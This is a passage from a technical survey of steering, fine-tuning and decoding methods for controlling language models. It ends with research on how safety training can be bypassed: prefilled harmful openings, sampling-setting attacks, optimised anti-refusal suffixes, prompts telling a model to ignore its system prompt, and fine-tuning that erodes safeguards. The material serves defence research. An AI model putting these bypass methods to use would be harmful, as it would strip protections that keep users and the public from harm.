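The steering vector shifts every input the same way, while LoRA's shift depends on the input $h_i$. For example, the steering vector $(0, 1)$ changes $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 2)$. A rank-1 LoRA update with $B = (0, 1)^\top$ and $A = (1, 0)$ also changes $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, but it leaves $(0, 1)$ unchanged. LoRA can therefore make the restaurant's assistant cheerful about desserts and neutral about allergies, provided the activations for the two topics differ.

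### Preference and utility curves

To compare the three forms, Xu and colleagues calculate preference and utility (the general ability to produce a valid answer) from the probabilities of two prepared answers, $A_p$ with the wanted property and $A_n$ with its opposite:

$$\mathrm{PrefOdds} = \ln \frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}, \qquad \mathrm{UtilOdds} = \ln \frac{P(A_p) + P(A_n)}{1 - P(A_p) - P(A_n)}$$

If a cheerful review has a probability of 0.03 and a gloomy one 0.01, preference is 1.10 and utility is $-3.18$. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.018 and 0.002, preference rises to 2.20 and utility falls to $-3.89$.

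Xu and colleagues changed the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and Qwen 2.5 7B at layer 14. The tasks covered psychopathic personality traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. They trained all three forms with two losses, and also tested a vector equal to the difference between average activations.

All the forms produced similar curves. Preference rose almost in a straight line at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility fell on either side of zero strength, then levelled off too. In some cases utility rose slightly at first, so a small intervention does not necessarily reduce it.

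Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary activations lie in a limited region that later layers have learned to read, and that a strong push moves them out of it. They describe the loss by a factor

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $m_0$ is the strength at which the activations are closest to the region, and $L$ and $p$ set how quickly the loss sets in. The utility curve follows $D(m)$, and the preference curve follows a straight line multiplied by it. These formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in most cases. The fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because positive and negative strengths have separate values of $m_0$, $L$ and $p$. The preference curve has nine adjustable numbers in all.

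The comparison also led to a new training loss, SPLIT, which rewards preference while keeping both prepared answers probable. On Gemma, training with SPLIT scored 1.62 for local weight updates, 1.64 for LoRA and 1.65 for steering vectors on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, while the simple difference vector scored 1.06. On these narrow tasks, how a vector was made mattered more than whether the change was in the weights or the activations.

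### Are preference and utility independent?

The calculation assumes that the probability of each answer is the product of a shared utility and a separate preference:

$$P(A_p) = P(u)\,P(p_p), \qquad P(A_n) = P(u)\,P(p_n), \qquad P(p_p) + P(p_n) = 1$$

Any two probabilities that sum to less than 1 fit this form, so the data can't contradict it. The test is whether $P(u)$, the sum of the two probabilities, measures what Xu and colleagues intend.

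Measured utility can fall even when the model's reviews are no worse, because the calculation covers only two of the thousands of good ways to word a restaurant review. If steering makes the model prefer a different cheerful review that is just as good, the two prepared reviews become less likely, which lowers measured utility.

Utility can also stay the same when the task fails. Suppose a customer wants a letter of complaint, and steering raises the probability of a cheerful letter from 0.01 to 0.03 while lowering that of an angry one from 0.03 to 0.01. The sum is still 0.04, but most of it now comes from the cheerful letter, which doesn't work as a complaint. For this request, preference and utility are clearly not independent. Ong and colleagues' study of 67 behaviours also casts doubt on independence, because steering one behaviour usually changed more than twenty others.

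Longer answers have lower probabilities, so Xu and colleagues sometimes use the average loss per token instead of the total. The resulting numbers are no longer probabilities of whole answers. If the typical token in each answer has a probability of 0.6, the two numbers add up to 1.2 and the utility formula is undefined.

The trade-off doesn't depend on this assumption, since it also appears in the AxBench grades. The similar curves are weaker evidence that the three forms do equal damage. A strength of 2 means something different for a weight matrix than for a vector, so a fair comparison requires measuring the loss of utility at the same gain in preference.

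### How closely a shift can match fine-tuning

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked where in a layer a shift can best imitate a weight update. Most current models use a feed-forward network of the form

$$F(h) = W_d\,k, \qquad k = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For small changes, steering the input $h$ has effects of the same form as updating $W_g$ and $W_u$. It misses the term $\Delta W_d\,k$, which comes from updating the last matrix. A shift after the network can supply this term.

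A shift at that point still misses changes in attention and in the residual stream. In one Llama model, the feed-forward output accounted for only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's full output. Adila and colleagues therefore apply their shift at the end of every layer, after the layer has added its results to the stream. The shift is $W_2 W_1 h$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are thin trained matrices, so it depends on the input, as LoRA's does.

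Trained this way, four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average across six tests of reasoning and reading. The method trained at most 0.04% as many parameters as the model has. LoRA trained about ten times as many and did worse on the two smallest models, but slightly beat full fine-tuning on the two larger ones. Constant vectors fell short of full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 4.7 points. The largest single loss was 11.8 points, for Qwen3-4B on ListOps, a test with long inputs. A shift can thus replace fine-tuning on many tasks, but it often has to depend on the input.

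The method also worked with reinforcement learning. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 10.2% to over 84%, while LoRA reached 81.5%.

Steering and fine-tuning still can't express exactly the same functions. A simplified layer outputs $x + F(x)$, the stream plus the network's result. Updating the network's last matrix changes $F(x)$ but not $x$, while a linear shift at the end of the layer acts on their sum. If $x$ and $F(x)$ point in the same direction, no such shift can double $F(x)$ without also doubling $x$.

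Adila and colleagues trained both kinds of change together. The two tended to learn the same thing, so they forced the outputs of the two to be perpendicular. On GSM8K, Gemma-3-1B scored 24.4% with the combination and 23.4% with full fine-tuning, while Llama-3.2-1B scored 31.1% and 32.2%, respectively.

### Turning a LoRA update into a steering vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, went in the opposite direction and converted finished LoRA updates into constant vectors. If $s_k$ is the strength of update $k$, the activations at a layer are approximately

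$$h'(x, s) \approx h(x) + \sum_k s_k\, \frac{\partial h'}{\partial s_k}(x, 0)$$

Each derivative is the direction in which the activations start to move as the program turns on an update. This direction depends on the prompt, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts to get one vector for each behaviour. Adding the vectors combines the behaviours.

The averaging causes one kind of error, because the right shift can differ between inputs. The rank-1 update described earlier shifts $(1, 0)$ by $(0, 1)$ and doesn't shift $(0, 1)$. The average of these two shifts is $(0, 0.5)$, which is half the right shift for the first input and an unwanted shift for the second.

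The other error comes from treating a curve as a straight line. Suppose one neuron computes $\max(0, wx)$ with a weight $w$ of 1. Lowering $w$ to 0.9 changes the output for $x = 2$ from 2 to 1.8 and leaves the output for $x = -2$ at 0. Both match the straight-line estimate. Lowering $w$ to $-1$ instead gives outputs of 0 for $x = 2$ and 2 for $x = -2$, but the estimate gives $-2$ and 0. Kunda and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error that depends on how sharply the activations curve as the strengths change. For a given curvature, doubling the strengths quadruples the limit.

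The method was tested on three small models and three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. Classifiers checked whether each answer had the requested style or combination of styles.

| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result from other steering methods | 2.6% | 45.8% | 44.1% | 30.3% |
| First-order steering | 19.8% | 65.9% | 53.6% | 46.4% |
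| Merged LoRA weights | 74.8% | 94.4% | 70.6% | 79.9% |

First-order steering reached 58% of the merged weights' average. The comparison favours the weights, because Kunda and colleagues steered at one layer but merged the updates at every layer. First-order steering's lead over the best other method was 39.3 points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only 3.3 on Mistral 7B and 0.7 on Gemma-4-E2B. These results use a special merging step that reduces the curvature. Without it, first-order steering's average was 42.6%.

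### Steering only some of the time

Adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing a bias only if the program adds the vector at every token of every request. Many uses of steering are conditional. For example, a restaurant could turn off the vector that makes its model cheerful whenever a customer mentions an allergy, but a fixed bias would affect those answers too. The model could learn the distinction through training if the examples covered both cases, whereas steering requires only a rule for when to add the vector.

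Steering also differs from changing a bias if the program steers the answer but not the prompt, because a changed bias would alter the keys and values that later layers compute for the prompt too. Switching a steering vector off halfway through an answer doesn't immediately restore the base model's behaviour, because the steered words and their cached keys and values remain.

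## The same task attempted at different levels

Two interventions that are equivalent in theory can behave quite differently in a real model, so researchers have to try both on the same task. They have done this most often for controlling repetition and toxic language, and for getting a model to mention a concept or follow an instruction. Few of these experiments cover every level.

### What makes a comparison fair

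A comparison should run the methods on the same model and tune each with similar care, because tuning alone can change a ranking. In the original AxBench tests, Wu and colleagues trained a steering vector on example answers, and it averaged 0.026 on the scale from 0 to 2. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a similar vector with the same type of loss on the same two models. They varied the strength during training and used 72 runs to search for good settings, and the average rose to 0.650.

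The prompt needs the same care, because a template filled in with the concept's name often does worse than a prompt written for the task.

The interventions should also be equally strong. Control strengths have different units at different levels, but KL divergence from the base distribution gives a common measure. In the soup example, forbidding "hot" raises the probability of "cold" from 0.245 to 0.731, with a divergence of 1.094. Adding about 3.8 to the logit of "cold" causes the same divergence but raises its probability to 0.935, so it is more effective if the aim is to get "cold".

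For whole texts, the divergences at successive tokens add up:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P'}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P'(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

A researcher can estimate how far an intervention at any level moves a model from its base version by letting the changed model write and comparing the two models' next-token distributions at each step. A large divergence isn't always damage, so the researcher can also compare the methods' effects at an equal loss of fluency or relevance, or compare the damage they do at an equal effect.

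The benchmarks discussed below either report each method at its best strength or plot its effect against the damage it does over a range of strengths. None of them compares methods at matched KL divergence.

### Penalising repetition in the logits

The looping text that Holtzman and colleagues documented came from GPT-2. Current models still loop, mostly in structured text. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, found loops in 21% of Qwen3-4B's answers to prompts for structured output and in none of its prose. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 16% and 7%.

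The usual remedy is a repetition penalty. The common multiplicative version uses a constant $\rho$ greater than 1 to lower the logit of every token already in the text:

$$z'_i = \begin{cases} z_i/\rho & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ \rho\, z_i & \text{if } z_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

If "hot" has already appeared and $\rho$ is 1.2, its logit falls from 2 to 1.67 and its probability from 0.665 to 0.587. If the model had produced logits of 12, 11 and 10 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities before the penalty would be the same, but the logit of "hot" would fall from 12 to 10 and its probability to 0.212. The strength of the penalty therefore changes when the same constant is added to every logit.

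Presence and frequency penalties avoid this problem by subtracting a constant from a token's logit, either once or for each time the token has appeared. But they still penalise text that has to repeat. A restaurant menu in JSON needs the word "price" for every dish. After 20 dishes, a frequency penalty of 0.1 has lowered the word's logit by 2, which cuts its odds against an unused word by a factor of 7.4.

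Under nucleus sampling, a penalty that is too weak may have no effect on a loop. Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token phrase and gives each token a probability of 0.95. Plain sampling completes another copy 60% of the time, so the loop soon ends. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps only the top token at every step, so the loop can't end until a penalty or a change in the model's predictions brings one of those probabilities below 0.9. Chen and Wang call this a lock. They fed eleven open models passages repeated up to 200 times. Over the last ten repetitions, 71% to 100% of the passages were still locked with nucleus sampling, and none were with plain sampling.

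A fixed penalty only raises the probability threshold above which the model gets locked in a loop. Subtracting 3 from the repeated token's logit raises that threshold from 0.9 to 0.9945, but a loop that keeps reinforcing itself can still exceed it. Escape is certain only if the penalty eventually grows larger than the logit advantage the model gives to continuing the loop.

DRY, a penalty popular among people who run models on their own computers, grows with the length of the copied passage. If a token would extend an exact match of $M$ earlier tokens, DRY subtracts $0.8 \times 1.75^{M-2}$ from its logit. The penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens and about 70 for a match of ten, while a single repeated word is not penalized. To protect formatting, DRY stops counting at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. In JSON these occur every few tokens, so the penalty stays small.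 Under DRY, 61% of locked passages stayed locked when the longest stretch between these characters was six tokens, compared with 0.2% when it was eight.

DRY also lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. A likely reason is that written calculations repeat expressions from one line to the next.

Chen and Wang propose penalizing a continuation by how often it has recurred instead of by how long the match is. Their program counts the earlier places, $c$, where the same 24 tokens preceded the same next token. Once $c$ reaches 2, it subtracts $0.8 \times 3^{c-2}$, so the penalty is 0.8 for two places and 21.6 for five. On 1,800 structured texts from five models, adding this penalty to DRY reduced loops from 167 to 34 and texts that ran to the length limit from 150 to 0, but kept DRY's loss of accuracy. Using the new penalty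 alone preserved the default accuracy and left one text running to the limit. It also produced fewer new items in lists.

### Damping the heads that copy

An attention-level change tries to weaken the mechanism that does the copying, whereas a penalty acts on the resulting repetition. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. After "The soup is hot. The soup is", such a head raises the logit of "hot". *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 account by Wang and colleagues, in which these heads come to outweigh the other heads' effect on the logits and the next-token distribution collapses onto the repeated text. Their remedy, called descaling, reduces the induction heads' influence.

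Suppose an induction head adds 3 to the logit of "hot". Halving the head's output lowers that logit by 1.5, if later layers don't compensate, and has little effect on words the head isn't copying. This is more selective than penalising every word already used. But the same head may be needed to copy a customer's name correctly.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) switched off attention heads at the point where a repetitive phrase began. Switching off the 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads sharply reduced repetition. Switching off more brought it back, and switching off random heads also reduced it somewhat. Induction heads therefore contribute to repetition, but the experiment doesn't show that they are the only cause.

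Other evidence suggests that repetition has more than one cause. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found two separate mechanisms that sustain repetition. One is a circuit of attention heads and feed-forward networks that also lets a model pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Damping this circuit might leave the other mechanism intact. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) looked for feed-forward neurons that drive repetition. In Gemma-2B, some of these neurons were in the same layers as induction heads, but in Pythia and LLaMA their layers didn't match closely.

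The main risk of damping induction heads is that the model will get worse at learning from examples in the prompt, because these heads are central to that ability. Damping them only once a loop has started should limit the harm. *LoopGuard* (2026) also intervenes during generation, by changing the KV cache to break the loop.

### Training a model not to loop

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a term to the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning:

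$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \ln\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

$C_t$ contains the tokens that have already appeared, except for the correct next token $x_t$. Suppose "hot" has already appeared and the correct next word is "cold". With $\alpha = 1$, the first term is 1.41 and the second is $-\ln(1 - 0.665) = 1.09$. If the model gave "hot" a probability of 0.99, the second term would be 4.6. If "hot" were the correct word, it would not be in $C_t$, and there would be no penalty for repeating it.

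The model thus learns from the training text which repetitions are right, while a fixed rule for changing logits can't separate right repetitions from wrong ones. But the model learns this only for text like its training data. A model trained on prose may still avoid writing "price" twenty times.

Training data also affects repetition more directly. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on data with different amounts of repetition. Models trained on more repetitive data produced more repetitive output. An experiment that kept the model from attending to repeated words during training supported the view that the data was the cause. This explanation is compatible with the one based on copying heads, because later work links repetition in the data to whether induction heads form.

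These results come from different models and measures, so they can't be used to rank the three levels. The evidence is best for intervening at the output, because Chen and Wang measured both the loops and the lost accuracy on several recent models. The case for damping attention heads is plausible, but the evidence about what else the model loses is less direct. Only training can teach the model when repetition is appropriate, but the classic method dates from the GPT-2 era, and its side effects still need testing on current models.

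### Reducing toxic language

Researchers have compared decoding with training longest on toxicity. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web and measured how often language models continued them with toxic text. Further training on non-toxic text worked better than banning a list of offensive words, but no method was completely reliable. A year later, Liu, Sap and colleagues compared DExperts with the same kind of further training on GPT-2. Both DExperts and GeDi produced less toxic text than further training did, but GeDi had a much higher perplexity, while that of DExperts was similar.

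Both methods could also suppress harmless text. In 2021, Xu, Pathak and colleagues found that detoxified models became worse at predicting text in African American English and text that mentions minority groups. The problem came largely from the data. Toxicity classifiers and labelled examples often associate a dialect or the name of a group with abuse because the two appear together in offensive posts, so a model that learns to avoid abuse also learns to avoid the dialect. Intervening at another level doesn't solve this problem if the intervention relies on the same labels, and average perplexity on mostly standard English will hardly show it.

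The study of DPO by Yang, Sondej and colleagues gives a closer match between levels. On Llama 3.1 8B, editing the activations reduced toxicity as much as training did, but damaged ordinary text more. The researchers did not check dialects or mentions of minority groups.

None of the newer benchmarks below measures how well each level reduces toxicity, so the old results are useful mainly as a warning about what to test. A current comparison would have to include an instruction-tuned model that is simply asked to avoid offensive language, since such a model can often do so without any intervention.

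### Prompting against steering and fine-tuning

AxBench was the first broad comparison of prompts, activation steering and weight changes on one task. Besides the scores given earlier, Wu and colleagues found that fully fine-tuning the smaller Gemma model scored 0.676, based on only 20 of the 500 concepts. Across both models, their own trained vector, ReFT-r1, averaged 0.543 and features from sparse autoencoders averaged 0.165. Prompting scored highest even though they chose the best strength for each concept and steering method, while prompts and fine-tuned models ran at a single setting.

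AxBench leaves out output-level methods and attention reweighting. Separate studies tested methods at those levels, such as SWAI, InstABoost and V-Steer, on other tasks and models.

Later methods narrowed the gap. RePS, proposed by Wu, Yu and colleagues, trains the intervention on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. It raises the probability of the answer with the concept when steering is on. When steering is reversed, it removes the concept's direction from the activations and raises the probability of the other answer. Unlike DPO, RePS doesn't keep the model close to the base model, because steering is meant to produce answers the base model would almost never write, such as a programming answer that mentions apple trees.

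The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 2. The tests of the two Gemma 3 models used 100 concepts and allowed longer answers, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

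On the smallest model, LoRA beat prompting. On the others, prompting led by a clear margin and LoRA did worse than the much smaller steering vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a longer search for settings might improve LoRA, so this is weak evidence against changing the weights. The prompting score seems solid, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran it on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079.

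Without an attack, prompting was also better than steering at suppressing ordinary concepts, scoring 1.258 compared with 1.031. The ranking reversed when the user's message told the model to ignore the system prompt. In that test, the task was to keep the model from following one of 20 simple rules, and on Gemma-3-27B the system prompt scored 0.275 and the steering vector 0.734. Larger models were easier to attack through the prompt, probably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

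### Counting more of the damage

A high AxBench score can hide damage to abilities the benchmark doesn't test. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built a wider benchmark, SteerScope, which compares 23 methods, including two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the two Gemma 2 models. Besides relevance and fluency, it tests knowledge, mathematics, reading, social bias, truthfulness, and how the model responds to harmful requests. Like AxBench, it omits output-level methods and attention reweighting. It lists ITI in its catalogue of methods but doesn't test it.

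For each method with an adjustable strength, the researchers plotted the gain in the concept score against the average damage across eleven measures. No steering method induced the concept more strongly than the tuned prompt without causing more damage. The best known alternative to the prompt was A-PSR, a version of the method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which trains steering at every layer to imitate the effect of a prompt. It did better than the prompt on AxBench's own scores, but not when the other kinds of damage were included. The average weights all eleven measures equally, so someone who cares mostly about one of them could reach a different conclusion.

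Some of the published figures, from Gemma-2-2B on 50 concepts, allow a comparison at nearly equal effect. Gains and losses are changes from the unmodified model on scales from 0 to 2, and the last column averages the results for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 1.029 |
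| Fixed prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.868 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 1.120 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 1.339 |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 | 0.465 |
| RePS vector | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 | 0.893 |

At these settings, the RePS vector and the tuned prompt induced the concept about equally well, but the vector reduced relevance more than four times as much and fluency twelve times as much. LoRA, which changes the weights, and FLAS, the multi-step method of Jin and colleagues, which changes the activations, also had nearly equal effects, but LoRA reduced relevance less than half as much as FLAS did.

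How LoRA compares with prompting depends heavily on the prompt. LoRA induced the concept far more strongly than the fixed prompt and lost exactly as much relevance, so anyone testing only that prompt would have concluded that LoRA was better. Compared with the tuned prompt, LoRA had a somewhat stronger effect but lost nearly three times as much relevance.

The methods learned from English examples, so testing them in the other languages shows how reliable they are. The answers usually still expressed the concept, but with most methods they lost more relevance and fluency than in English. FLAS was an exception, because its gain fell by more than half. Its high AxBench score in English is therefore weak evidence of how it would work for a restaurant with foreign customers.

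Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same questions they used for scoring, which favours methods with many settings to try. This bias helps steering, so it doesn't explain why the prompt did better. All the trained methods also had only 72 pairs of answers per concept. Some, including LoRA, A-PSR and FLAS, needed most of that data to reach their full effect, and more examples might help them further.

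### Instructions, tools and longer tasks

Making a model mention a concept such as apple trees in every answer is an artificial task, since few customers want that. *RealControlBench*, from October 2026, tests control that an application might need. It compares a plain instruction in the prompt with several kinds of activation steering and with ITI, which changes the outputs of selected attention heads. It does not include output-level or weight-level methods.

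In the first task, the answer had to follow a simple rule, such as using only lower case, avoiding commas, or ending with a fixed sentence. The steered models were given only the question, so the vector had to supply the rule. In the second, the model had a list of software tools and had to call one, ask for missing information, or explain that no tool fitted. If it correctly asked or declined, it was then given what was missing and had to make the right call. The follow-up score counts only cases where both steps succeeded. The table gives the percentage of successes, with the best steering method chosen separately for each figure.

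| Test | Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a rule | Prompting | 95.6 | 90.9 | 89.9 |
| | Best steering | 39.3 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| First tool decision | Prompting | 40.5 | 41.0 | 65.7 |
| | Best steering | 42.0 | 29.2 | 46.3 |
| Follow-up | Prompting | 24.5 | 20.8 | 45.3 |
| | Best steering | 18.3 | 4.0 | 26.5 |

Prompting did much better than steering on rules, even though the researchers had picked the best steering settings using the test questions themselves. No steering method produced the fixed final sentence, "Hope this helps!", while prompting still worked. It is not obvious how a vector that raises a general tendency could specify an exact string of words, whereas attention heads can copy the words from a prompt.

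On Qwen3-8B, three steering methods beat prompting on the first tool decision. The best used the main direction of variation in the activations and scored 42.0%, compared with 40.5% for prompting, a difference of nine cases in 600. On the follow-up, it succeeded in only 65 of 400 cases (16.3%), while prompting succeeded in 98. A prompt can state when the model should ask, but the program kept the same vector switched on after the missing information arrived, so a push towards asking questions may have continued when the model should have acted.

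Steering did slightly better than prompting in longer conversations, where the model used tools over many turns. The best steering method completed 10.5% of these conversations on Qwen3-8B, compared with 9.5% for prompting, and 7.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4.7%. On Gemma-2-9B the difference was one conversation out of 600. At these rates, both approaches are far from usable for this task on models of this size.

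Steering also had small advantages where an instruction doesn't tell the model how to improve. On 280 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 81.4% without help, 79.3% with an added instruction and 84.3% with the best vector. The gains didn't carry over consistently to harder problems. No vector improved Qwen's score on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems. On Llama, the two vectors that helped most on the original problems lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 6.7% to 3.3%, or from two correct answers to one.

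When the aim was to shorten the reasoning, prompting cut it most on all three models. A prompt shortened Llama's reasoning by 29.6% and lowered its accuracy from 50.6% to 47.2%. The strongest vector shortened it by 22.8% but lowered accuracy to 33.8%.

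## Who controls each level, and how long safety measures last

A benchmark tests an intervention while it is switched on, but a safety measure also has to withstand attempts to remove it. Whether people can remove it depends on where it acts and what access they have to the model.

### Access at each level

| Level | Customer of a hosted model | Company that serves the model | Anyone who holds the weights |
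|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Can use the settings on offer and discard finished answers | Can apply or remove any measure | Can apply or remove any measure |
| Attention and activations | Can only change the prompt | Can apply or remove any measure | Can apply or remove any measure |
| Weights | Can only use a fine-tuning service, if the company offers one | Can retrain or edit the model | Can retrain or edit their own copy |

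Output-level and attention-level measures are part of the program that runs the network, so they are not included when a developer releases only the weights. The developer can publish that program too, but nobody has to use it. A constant steering vector is a partial exception because an engineer can store it in the model as a bias, though anyone who has the weights can subtract it.

A weight-level change is part of every copy of the model, so a model that has learned to refuse will still refuse on a stranger's computer. The new owner can train it further, though, and later training, even on harmless data, can gradually undo the change. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing weight-level safeguards consistently failed within several hundred training steps or fewer. The developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

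### Safety training in the first few tokens

Safety training may wear away so easily because much of it affects only the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer that another model had written. At every position $k$ in each answer, they measured how far safety training had moved the next-token distribution:

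$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the two models' predictions were close.

A second test showed how much a reply's opening words matter. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The Llama base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When Qi and colleagues made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people rarely refuse and then comply, so the base models had already learned to follow the start of a refusal with more refusal.

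A shallow change can look safe. Suppose the base model starts a harmful answer with a probability of 0.5 and completes it with a probability of 0.8 once it has started. The probability of a complete harmful answer is then 0.4. Training that lowers only the first number to 0.001 reduces this to 0.0008. But if something else supplies the harmful opening, the model still completes the answer 80% of the time.

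Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write demonstrations don't write half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

### Training refusals to go deeper

To deepen the training, Qi and colleagues gave the Llama chat model 256 examples of this unnatural kind. In half of them the refusal came at once, and in the rest it followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary requests, paired with the model's original replies, to preserve its other behaviour. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

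| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Reply starts with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Attacker varies the sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Attacker adds text optimised to prevent a refusal | 36.5 | 18.4 |

The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The third row also shows that control at the output can undo control in the weights, which gives a provider a reason to limit the settings it offers. The deeper training didn't make the model safe against deliberate retraining on harmful data.

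To address that problem, Qi and colleagues tried a different fine-tuning loss, which keeps the distribution of the first five tokens close to the original. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the Llama model gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the new one. After fine-tuning on a harmless summarisation task, the rates of harmful answers were 23.4% and 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good with the new loss. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model scored 41.7% with the ordinary loss and 37.4% with the new one. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can make its customers use such a loss, but anyone who holds the weights can choose a different one.

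These models date from 2023 and 2024. Later studies suggest that the depth of safety training depends on how developers do it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. This separation was strong only when the program inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and was much weaker at the answer's own tokens. The information is therefore present deep in a response, even when the model keeps writing.

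*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. The total suppression was about three times that of standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training. Standard preference training therefore leaves much of the later text weakly protected, and better training can strengthen that protection.

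### Pushing the first two tokens towards a refusal

If the opening of a response largely decides whether a model refuses, a program can also intervene there without changing the model's weights. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed that when an attack succeeds, words that could begin a refusal are often still among the most likely first tokens. Their method, *SafeDecoding*, makes those words more likely.

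It needs a second version of the model, the expert. Xu and colleagues had the original model answer 36 harmful requests, kept only the refusals, and used them to train the expert with LoRA. For the first two tokens of every reply, the program runs both versions and considers only tokens that rank high in both. It scores each one as

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(x) - p(x)\big)$$

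with $\alpha = 3$, and then rescales the scores. DExperts uses the same idea with logits instead of probabilities.

Suppose that under an attack the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "I", the start of "I cannot", 0.2. The expert gives them 0.45 and 0.35. The scores are $0.6 - 0.45 = 0.15$ for "Sure" and $0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65$ for "I", so the reply begins like a refusal. After two tokens the original model continues alone.

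On Vicuna-7B, an early chat model with weak safety training, six kinds of attack succeeded 40% to 100% of the time without the method and 0% to 9% with it. Generating each token took 7% longer with the method. The success rates come from a search for refusal phrases, so a reply that refuses and then complies counts as safe. Xu and colleagues found such reversals in 31 of 250 responses. GPT-4's ratings of harm, which don't depend on set phrases, also fell, from 3.6–4.9 out of 5 to 1.1–1.4.

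The method risks needless refusals, since the expert has learned to refuse and the program exaggerates what it learned. Xu and colleagues limited the method to two tokens partly because using it throughout could make answers too cautious. They measured the loss of quality on harmless requests. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of 10, Vicuna fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2 from 6.38 to 6.07. These scores reflect any decline in quality, so they don't show how often the models refused harmless requests. Llama 2's score fell more, and it had less to gain because most of the attacks had rarely worked on it without the method.

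### Suppressing knowledge or never teaching it

A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it. Unlearning uses further training to suppress the knowledge itself. Filtering removes the relevant documents from the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues compared the two on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

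They wanted to keep out biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter works in two stages:

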